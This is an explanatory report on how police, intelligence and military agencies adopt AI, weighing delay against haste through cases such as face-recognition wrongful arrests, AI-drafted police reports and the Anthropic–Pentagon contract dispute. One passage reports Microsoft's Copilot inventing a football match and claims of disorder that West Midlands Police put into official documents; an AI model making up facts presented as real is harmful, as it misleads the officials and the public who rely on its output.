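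The WannaCry attack of May 2017 followed this pattern. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March, but many British hospitals had not installed it or were running versions of Windows too old to receive it. Finding the flaw sooner would not have protected them. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that the health service cancelled 19,000 appointments because of the attack.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argues that defenders can't hand their work to AI as freely as attackers can (cited in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds and usually loses little when it fails. A defending program works on live systems, where a bad fix can cut off every employee who works from home. He concludes that a person has to weigh each step and answer for it. He recommends starting with low-risk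 jobs, such as summarising threat reports, and improving ordinary security in the meantime.

This makes some delay reasonable. An agency has little excuse for not using AI to look for flaws in its own systems, since a false alarm wastes an hour of an engineer's time. Delay is easier to justify when the AI would change the settings of a police force's emergency call system.

The December test could weaken the argument for relying on ordinary precautions, because Zero Energy was much better protected than most networks and was still compromised. On the day the institute published the result, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Criminals do not yet seem to attack at that level. When they do, an agency that has fixed only the well-known weaknesses will still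 be exposed.

### Unread evidence

Slow adoption can also do harm when evidence comes in faster than people can read it. In November 2022 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that more than 25,000 phones, computers and other devices were waiting to be examined.

A small increase in speed can turn a growing backlog into a shrinking one. Suppose a police laboratory receives 100 phones a week and can examine 95, so its backlog grows by 260 a year. If software makes the laboratory 10 percent faster, it can examine about 104 a week, and the backlog shrinks by more than 200 a year. A laboratory that could already examine 120 phones a week would gain much less from the same software. The DEA's intelligence office was in that position, because it read its reports by hand but had no backlog.

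Software has to speed up the step that is causing the delay. A model that summarises messages does not help a laboratory whose main difficulty is unlocking phones, and a detective who has a good summary may still wait months for a court date.

Delay does the most obvious harm when police are sorting images of child sexual abuse, because a child in an unseen picture may still be living with the abuser. Since 2014 British police have used a national database that recognises known images. The Home Office has said that reviewing a typical case of 10,000 images takes an hour after matching, down from as much as three days, though this figure does not come from a controlled study. Much of the saving comes from comparing files by their digital fingerprints, a simple technique that needs no AI. It cannot recognise pictures the police have never seen, but AI can help with those by guessing which ones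 show abuse and putting the worst first.

AI has also helped to identify victims. In the summer of 2023, Homeland Security Investigations, an American agency, brought together specialists from several countries for three weeks to work on old, unsolved cases. Using face recognition and machine learning that improved poor images, they made 311 probable identifications of previously unidentified victims. The agency said that police rescued several of them from ongoing abuse. Dozens of experts working full-time for three weeks would probably have solved some of these cases without new software, and there was no comparison group to show how many. Even if AI accounted for only a small share, a year's delay in adopting it would have left some children with their abusers for another year.

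### Missed warnings

Intelligence agencies have a history of missing warnings in their own files. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told the American embassy in Abuja that he was worried about his son's extremist views. On Christmas Day the son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. A White House review found that the government had held enough information that it might have stopped him, but nobody had put it together. One check failed to show that he had an American visa because somebody had misspelled his name.

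This is a fair example of slow adoption doing harm, though not of a need for the latest technology, because software that tolerates spelling mistakes was already common in 2009.

MI5 had better tools before the Manchester Arena bombing but still acted too late. David Anderson described the episode in his 2017 review of that year's attacks. MI5 had investigated the bomber, Salman Abedi, in 2014 and closed his case. In 2017 a computer search of more than 20,000 closed cases picked out Abedi and a small number of other people for another look. MI5 arranged to discuss them on 31 May, but Abedi killed 22 people on 22 May. A faster algorithm would have helped only if MI5 had also held the meeting sooner.

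MI5 could not have investigated everyone in its files. Suppose one of 20,000 people is preparing an attack, and a tool wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others. It would produce about 200 false suspects along with the real one. Following one person around the clock takes a large team, so no service could watch them all. AI can shorten the list or rank it better, but an agency with too few investigators gains little from getting 200 names faster.

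Sometimes an agency finds a warning and doesn't believe it. Israel's military intelligence was one of the world's most advanced users of AI before Hamas attacked in October 2023. The New York Times reported that Israeli officials had obtained a detailed plan of such an attack more than a year earlier, and that a colonel had dismissed an analyst's warning that Hamas was practising it. More AI adoption would not have corrected the colonel's belief that the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities.

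All three cases are failures, which makes them a biased sample. Agencies seldom publicise the plots they stop, so outsiders cannot count how often software has found a warning in time.

### What police have gained from AI

Face recognition offers the best chance of measuring what a slow police force gives up, because many forces have used it for years.

For *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues studied 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. They compared how violent crime changed in cities whose police started using face recognition with how it changed in cities without it. Homicide and other serious violence fell relative to the comparison cities, and the researchers found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violence. (An earlier study that Johnson also led had linked face recognition to larger racial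 disparities in arrests.)

Comparing changes removes the effect of fixed differences between cities, such as one having always been more violent, but not the effect of other things that changed at the same time. A police department that buys face recognition may also be buying cameras, hiring analysts and setting up a unit to solve shootings. The study also records only whether a department had the technology, not how often it used it. Its results are a reason to take the benefits seriously, but they do not show how many additional murders a city has for each year its police delay adoption.

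New York City's police department ran 9,850 facial recognition searches in 2019 and got 2,510 possible matches. Of these, 68 were in murder cases, which is a lot for a city that had a little over 300 murders that year. But a possible match is only a lead, and the department did not report how many of those cases it would have solved without the searches.

London's Metropolitan Police publishes more detail about live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025, it used the cameras 203 times and scanned about 3.1 million faces. The software produced 2,077 alerts, and officers made 962 arrests. Ten alerts were wrong. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, and none of the ten was arrested.

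The force puts the error rate at 0.0003 percent, which is the number of false alerts as a share of all the faces it scanned. An officer who receives an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which was about one in 200. Both rates are low, but neither counts the wanted people the cameras missed. In a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, the software recognised 89 percent of the people on the list who walked past.

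The arrests are harder to interpret than the errors. They average nearly five per deployment but make up under 1 percent of all the arrests the force makes in a year. Police might have found some of these people by knocking on their doors. To measure the benefit, the force would have to send out similar teams with and without the cameras and compare the results, including what happened in court.

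A better-designed study of another tool found that it did not save officers a significant amount of time. For *No Man's Hand* (2024), Ian Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized American department to write reports with or without AI software, and analyzed 755 reports. The result suggests that departments that wanted the software for its speed had lost nothing by waiting to buy it, although it may have improved since and may produce better reports at the same speed.

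### Letting others go first

An agency that waits can learn from results like these. In business, the company that opens a market often fails. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced the history of 50 product categories in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) and found that 47 percent of the pioneers had failed. The companies that led each market early in its growth had entered, on average, 13 years after the pioneer. A police force has even less reason than a company to be first, because it doesn't compete with other forces for customers.

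Waiting also saves money. Taking over the simulated network cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. An agency that bought a year of searches just before the cheaper model came out would have paid more than twice as much for the same result.

A fast follower must be able to adopt a tool quickly once others have shown that it works. That takes clean data, a contract that lets the agency buy quickly, and staff who can tell whether another agency's success would carry over. An American agency that waits two years for good evidence and then starts a three-year purchase gets the tool five years late. Many of the agencies that could claim to be waiting sensibly have made none of these preparations.

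The strategy also fails if everybody waits, or if those who go first keep their results to themselves.

### Other ways to close the gap

Adopting the same tool as an adversary is often a poor way to stop them. The hypothetical fraud gang's chatbot raised its income from $20,000 to $48,000. If banks held suspicious payments for a day and this cut the gang's income by 60 percent, it would earn $19,200, less than before it had the chatbot. A police chatbot that helped detectives write up the cases would not reduce the gang's income until someone arrested its members, who may be on another continent.

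Australia's experience suggests that such measures can work even while criminals take up AI. Australians reported losing about A$3.1 billion to scams in 2022 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, a fall of about a third during the two years in which chatbots became widely available to fraudsters. In that period, the government opened a National Anti-Scam Centre, banks added checks on payments, and phone companies blocked more scam calls. Reported losses are an imperfect measure, however, and they might have fallen without the reforms.

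A faster tool may also speed up work that was not holding an agency back, as Maven seems to have done in the Iran campaign. Even the number of strikes there measures effort and does not show whether the bombing achieved what the government wanted. A fraud squad could make the same mistake by counting the files its AI has read instead of the money the squad has recovered.

### When waiting is expensive

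Suppose a new tool would save a police force £20,000 a month if it works, but would save nothing and cost £600,000 to undo if it fails. The force can buy now or wait a year to see whether it works for a neighbouring force. If one in three such tools fails, waiting gives up £160,000 of savings on average but avoids £200,000 of losses, so the force should wait. If only one in ten fails, waiting gives up £216,000 to avoid £60,000, so the force should buy.

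Delay matters more when the harm it allows cannot be undone. A police force can catch up after a year of slow paperwork, but it cannot make up for a year in which a child stayed with an abuser. An intelligence service cannot make informants' names secret again once a rival has stolen them. Delay is easier to justify when the tool's own mistakes are irreversible. A mistake that leads to an unnecessary check of a computer wastes an hour, but one that leads to a wrongful arrest can make someone lose their job.

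Delay therefore matters most where the harm is severe and growing, AI speeds up the step holding the work back, and staff can easily catch its mistakes. The agency must also be able to act on what it finds, and must not have neglected a simpler remedy. Searching the government's own networks for flaws meets these conditions if someone then fixes the flaws. So does sorting abuse images, if trained investigators check the results. Drafting routine reports does not, and a force loses little by waiting for a good trial. Live face recognition is harder to judge because its measured error rate is low, but nobody has measured how much crime it prevents.

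## What has gone wrong when agencies adopted AI in haste?

An agency adopts AI in haste when its staff rely on a tool before anyone has tested it on their kind of work, trained them to use it or decided what they must check. The public learns about the results mainly from lawsuits, official inquiries and a few controlled trials. These sources are more useful for understanding how failures happen than for estimating how common they are, because a wrongful arrest may lead to a lawsuit, but a bad lead that a detective discards leaves no record.

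### Wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false face match. The ACLU of Florida later counted 15, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine by March 2026. The true number is probably higher, because police do not always tell the court or the defendant that they used face recognition.

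Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she says she has never visited. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were working on a similar case, ran the photographs on the suspects' fake identity cards through face-recognition software, which Fargo's police did not have. The software pointed to Lipps, and West Fargo's police shared the result with Fargo. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted pictures from the banks' cameras.

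A fraudster can put anybody's picture on a fake card, so even a correct match would have identified only the person in the picture, who could easily be another victim. To link Lipps to the crime, the detectives needed to compare her with the person the cameras had filmed.

A prosecutor's office still let the case proceed, and US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reported that bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Her lawyers told KFGO (2026) that officers knew where she lived, and said they had seen no sign that anyone checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. West Fargo's police had the same match but decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone.

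Fargo's police chief first said that his officers had used the right safeguards. He later apologised for the department's mistakes and banned the use of other departments' face-recognition software. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) quotes him calling the case "a big training issue". Lipps is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Haste was a cause, because detectives relied on a technology whose results they had not learned to interpret.

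Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail after face-recognition software linked her to a suspect's picture. A bank investigator had emailed the picture to a list of police officers and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through the software and sent back her name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from software, but told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized", which sounds as if a witness had identified her.

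In most of the cases on Yu and Wessler's list, an ordinary check would have cast doubt on the match.

| Person arrested | Where and when | What police overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprint results, which they did not wait for |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | His tattooed arms |
| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, on Maryland warrants, 2021 | Social media posts that placed her in Oklahoma |
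| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | He was eight inches taller than the suspect |

Slower adoption would not have prevented all of these arrests. Detroit's police had been using face recognition for more than five years when they arrested Woodruff. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, although he was able to show that he had not been at the bank. According to his lawsuit, the department had a policy that a match was only a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let his case against the detective go ahead, ruling that police cannot arrest someone "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). If Osorio's account is right, the detective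 ignored the department's own sensible policy.

### Why a large database produces false matches

Suppose police use software to compare a picture of a thief with a state's 10 million driving-licence photographs. If the software wrongly matches a stranger to the thief once in 100,000 comparisons, one search will produce about 100 false matches. If the thief's photograph is in the database and the software finds it, the police will have his name among about 100 wrong ones, so each name has about a 1 percent chance of being right. If he has no licence in that state, all the names are wrong.

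The same software would produce far fewer false matches with a smaller database. If it searched 10,000 custody photographs, it would produce a false match only about one time in ten. Only about one in 200 of the live alerts in London was wrong, partly because the cameras there look for people on a list of wanted suspects, not for every driver in a state. But a smaller database is less likely to contain the thief.

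Many police systems also return a fixed number of the closest faces, however poor the resemblance, so a search produces names even when the culprit is not in the database. The scores beside those names are easy to misread. In Florida, police arrested Robert Dillon after software gave a "93 percent match" between him and a man who had tried to lure a 12-year-old girl about 300 miles from Dillon's home, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Such a score measures how similar two pictures are, not the chance that Dillon was the man.

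### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, had to advise on whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police wanted to keep them out. On 24 October the force told the group in a written report that Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had made up that match.

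The force took months to admit this. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in December that the error came from "social media scraping". In January he told them that the force did not use AI and somebody had found the match through a Google search. He corrected himself in a letter six days later. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that the use of Copilot appeared to have been unauthorised and that staff had not told Guildford about it at first.

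Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, pointed out that the invented match did not cause the ban, because the group had already decided on it on 16 October. But the committee found that Copilot had also produced false claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in 2024, and that the force had included some of them in a letter to the group on 10 October. Cooke's review, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), found that officers did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, though he thought the errors would have been in their commanders' minds. AI may therefore have contributed to the original decision, but nobody can say how much.

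People made many mistakes without using Copilot. The report of 24 October said Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. The Dutch told Cooke's inspectors the number was 1,200, and Guildford later described the higher figure as a "professional assumption". The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into the river, but the person who went into the water was a Maccabi fan. Most of the eight errors Cooke listed made the Maccabi fans look more dangerous than they had been. He blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit one's existing beliefs.

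Haste made this worse. The group's chair asked for the written report after the ban had caused a public outcry, so the force had about a week to produce it. Some of the material never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in the report. A quick check of West Ham's fixtures would have revealed the mistake.

The ban shut out Maccabi's supporters and damaged the force's relations with Birmingham's Jewish community. Guildford has since retired. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member who allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

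### Mistakes in police reports

A mistake in an officer's account of an arrest can be hard to find, because the officer may be the only person who could correct it. In Utah, software that writes reports from body-camera recordings picked up a film playing in the background and reported that the officer had turned into a frog. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that the mistake was harmless because it was obvious, and that a different film could have led to a dangerous error.

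The same memo describes experiments at Carnegie Mellon University in which researchers asked experienced officers to correct reports containing deliberate mistakes. The officers missed many of the mistakes, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. The participants had no training in editing AI text and nothing was at stake, so officers at work might do better, though they might do worse at the end of a long shift.

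Checking an AI-generated report may be difficult partly because reading it can change what people remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, tested how an AI-generated report affected them. They found that errors in such a report could distort people's memories, and that actively reviewing the text only partly protected them. The participants had only read a summary, however, and an officer who was at the scene would probably remember the incident better.

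Prosecutors have started to worry about police using AI to write reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, warned police about an otherwise excellent report in which AI had included an officer who was not at the scene. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI in their written narratives. Neither warning identifies anyone convicted because of an AI error.

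Beschizza (2026), in *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence*, reports that a Derbyshire officer is under criminal investigation over claims that the officer used AI to fabricate evidence. If the claims are true, this was misconduct rather than hasty adoption, although AI may have made it easier.

### Software that did not save time

Police departments accept some of these risks because suppliers promise enormous savings. Axon and Truleo, which both sell report-writing software, have claimed that it cuts the time officers spend on reports by 80 to 90 percent. Axon's figure of 82 percent comes from a testimonial by the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*

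The best test of such claims, a randomised trial by Adams and colleagues, found no significant time saving. The trial took place in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024 and used Axon's Draft One. The researchers measured how long officers took from opening each report form to submitting it.

The main estimate is too imprecise to be very useful, because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. The estimate for the 732 reports that took less than four hours is more precise. Officers with the software took about two minutes longer per report on average, with a margin of error from six minutes saved to ten minutes lost. An 82 percent cut would have saved about 40 minutes. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant time saving.

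Adams and colleagues suggest that writing an account of the incident is only part of completing a report. Officers also have to fill in separate entries for every witness and piece of property, and many already use templates for common offences. The trial covered one department and an early version of the software, built on GPT-4, so it does not rule out time savings elsewhere or with a better model.

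The trial gives a reason to distrust testimonials. In a survey afterward, 48 percent of the officers who had used the software said it had saved them time.

Later studies have also been discouraging. In one that the ACLU describes, 92 senior officers judged 80 reports without knowing that AI had helped to write 20 of them. They could not tell which ones, and they rated the two kinds about equally overall, but they gave the AI-assisted reports lower marks for accuracy. Accuracy was one of five ratings, and if the five were independent, at least one difference this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The officers had not been at the scene, so they could judge only how accurate a report seemed.

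The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* covers a different tool, which Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tested to turn video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The tool's statements were harder to read than those written by officers and contained some invented details. Adams, quoted by the ACLU, says that the tool added 18.5 minutes to each incident. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, also conclude that such software does not save time and can introduce errors that officers miss when reviewing the text.

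Two police departments tried the software before committing to it. Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month test because officers spent much of the time they had saved on checking the drafts, according to the digital rights group EFF. Manchester also dropped it, Techdirt reported.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013 Chicago's police began using a computer model to list the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. The first version of the list, called the Strategic Subject List, had 426 names. It relied mainly on arrest records, especially whether somebody had been arrested alongside a person who was later murdered. Officers were supposed to use it to prevent violence.

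Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. In a study published in 2016, they found that being on the list made no difference to a person's chance of being shot or murdered but made arrest for a shooting more likely. Officers had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and some seem to have used the list to look for suspects after a shooting.

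The model was much better than guesswork but still of little use. Of the 405 people murdered in Chicago in the year after the list came out, three were on it. About 0.7 percent of the people on the list were murdered, more than 40 times the rate for the whole city. But even if the police had prevented all three murders, the city would still have had 402.

The police department replied that RAND had studied an early version and that later ones were more accurate. Those versions also scored hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom had never been convicted of anything. The department abandoned the programme in November 2019. Two months later the city's inspector general criticised the programme's unreliable scores, poor training and weak controls on who could see the data.

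Haste explains much of this failure. The department gave officers the list before working out how they should use it, then expanded the programme after an independent study had found no benefit. It could have learned the same lesson from a trial in two or three districts, with far fewer people on file.

### Military and intelligence errors

Public evidence of AI errors in intelligence work is scarce because agencies keep their mistakes secret when they can. Two military cases are better documented, though neither can be blamed on the machine alone.

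In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. A board of inquiry held by Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, partly because its criteria were too broad. The Tornado's own identification signal was not working. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react fast and trust the system. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily consult others who might have had better information. Many people would not call the Patriot AI, because it followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but a crew with a modern system could make the same mistake.

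The evidence for the second case comes from journalism. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a program named Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army checked a sample, found the program right about 90 percent of the time, and then let staff approve a target in as little as 20 seconds. The army denied that Lavender was a list of people to attack and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

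If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Nobody outside the army knows how many of them it attacked. People under pressure to find more targets decided to accept that error rate and to spend 20 seconds on a check. According to the officers, people also decided to bomb junior militants at home and accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each, and those civilians would have died even if Lavender had made no mistakes.

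### People make mistakes too

Supporters of these tools reply that the people who would otherwise make the decisions also make mistakes. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People had picked out a car without an AI program and, after watching it for hours, convinced themselves that the driver was a terrorist. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication.

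Eyewitnesses are often wrong. A 2015 review by the psychologist Gary Wells and colleagues combined studies of more than 6,000 real police line-ups. Witnesses picked a "filler", someone the police knew to be innocent, about 24 percent of the time. Professionals also make mistakes. In a 2014 experiment, Australian passport officers comparing people with photographs accepted the wrong person 14 percent of the time.

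The figure for London's live cameras, one false alert in 200, looks far better but measures a different task. The witnesses were trying to recall a stranger they might have seen for a few seconds, while the cameras compared passers-by with photographs the police already had. Searching a big database with a blurred picture is a harder test for the software. In 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that the software would name the wrong person about 96 percent of the time if his officers relied on it alone.

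A human check also catches fewer of the software's mistakes when the human is likely to make the same ones. Suppose detectives suspect a man because he owned the getaway car. If a witness then picks him out of a line-up, that is useful new evidence, because the car has nothing to do with his face. But if software chose him from 10 million people because he resembles the robber, the witness may pick him for the same reason. Yu and Wessler link at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups or photo arrays of this kind.

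People and software can complement each other under better conditions. In a 2018 study by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology and several universities, one trained face examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners working together. The examiners were specialists with time to study the pictures, unlike a patrol officer glancing at a match on a phone.

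There is too little evidence to say whether officers who write reports with AI make more factual mistakes than officers who write them without it. To find out, researchers would have to compare both kinds of report with video of the incidents.

### How long a failure lasts

A public failure can make an agency use AI much less for years. Detroit's police made three wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches and accepted strict new limits in a 2024 legal settlement. Their facial recognition searches have fallen by 91 percent since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Part of that drop is an improvement, since the settlement was meant to stop careless searches, but officers may also be missing good leads.

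West Midlands Police switched off Copilot for the whole force, including staff who had used it only for routine work. Police Oracle's *Police chief 'absolutely determined' to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reported in March that it was still off. But more than 20 other British forces kept using Copilot, according to GB News' *Police STILL working with AI tool used to support Maccabi fan ban*.

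Suppliers can also withdraw their products. In June 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to American police, and IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition altogether. All three had faced criticism over the technology's higher error rates for women and people with darker skin. Police could still buy it from smaller companies, so the withdrawal mainly changed which products they used.

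Hasty adoption can also do lasting damage to an individual officer's credibility. If an officer swears that a report is accurate and a court learns that AI invented part of it, defence lawyers can raise the matter every time that officer testifies. The officer may well then refuse to use even a good AI tool.

Fargo's police now face a $10 million lawsuit over software they never owned. A failed trial does much less harm. Anchorage's police spent three months finding out that Draft One did not suit them, and they can still test a later version.

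## Does faster adoption weaken oversight?

A face-matching tool that never made a mistake would prevent wrongful arrests caused by false matches, but it would also help a government find anyone it wanted. Courts, legislators and watchdogs are supposed to decide when agencies may use that power, but an agency that adopts the tool quickly can start using it before they have decided.

### Cost as a limit on surveillance

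Watching many people used to require a large staff. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to spy on civil rights groups and anti-war protesters at home and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. That is about 67 people per agent. The need for staff did not prevent the abuse, but it kept the files to a tiny share of a population of 200 million.

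In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated the cost to the FBI of following one suspect for that long.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
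|---|---|---|
| Secret pursuit with five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the cheapest phone company | $0.04 | $30 |

Bankston and Soltani proposed that if a new technique costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one, courts should treat it as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. They admitted that the factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary. They welcomed more efficient policing, but argued that a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits. They offered the rule only for location tracking. If courts applied it more widely, it could penalise a tool that only helped a detective read lawfully seized emails ten times faster.

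Their prices leave out the cost of analyzing the data a tracker collects. Language models reduce this cost. Suppose an analyst paid $50 an hour needs two hours to make sense of a month of one person's movements. Doing this for 100,000 people would cost $10 million and keep about 77 analysts busy for a year. If a model could do it for ten cents a person, it would cost $10,000.

Older software mostly linked records that shared a name or a phone number. An article in Just Security describes studies in which language models identified who wrote anonymous posts and inferred people's politics from text that did not mention politics. An analyst could ask such a model who in a dataset was likely to join a protest. The article's author works at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits. The article shows what the models can do but does not show how the Pentagon has used them.

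### Data that agencies buy

Changes in the law since 2012 have not closed this gap. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records, and in June 2026 it extended the requirement to much shorter periods. The government argues that the 2018 ruling covers data it forces a company to produce, but not data it buys.

The US government buys a lot of personal data. In 2020 Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Salon (2026) reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed to Congress in March 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' data, including location histories. The House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, according to The Regulatory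 Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026). The Senate did not take up the bill. The rush to adopt AI has made this gap in the warrant requirement matter more, but did not create it, since agencies were buying such data before language models were useful for analysing it.

Camera networks raise the same problem. The Congressional Research Service (2026) used number-plate readers as its main example of how AI-assisted surveillance might conflict with the Fourth Amendment. 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 plate readers across the country in May 2025 for a woman who had had an abortion. Posting an officer at each of those cameras around the clock would take about 250,000 people, even with no days off.

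### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, fought publicly over who should limit the military's use of AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

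In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not reliably run autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible in surveillance.

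On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" terms. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and bar it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that, as far as the company knew, the two limits had not delayed the military's adoption of its models.

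On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The government had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for a top-secret clearance, but it formally designated the company a risk on 3 March, a week after the meeting. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

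Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the label. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Michael also said the company wanted an "approval role" in operations, and later explained that it had offered to consider exceptions to its two limits if the Pentagon called in real time. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how Claude was used in an operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

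Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it, and that the older law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not apply. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

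On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the newer law, from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working. The majority held that good intentions were no defence because the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It accepted that Anthropic might be unable to switch off an installed model, but pointed out that the company trains each new version and that the Pentagon cannot use old ones forever. It also disagreed with Lin about the motive, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

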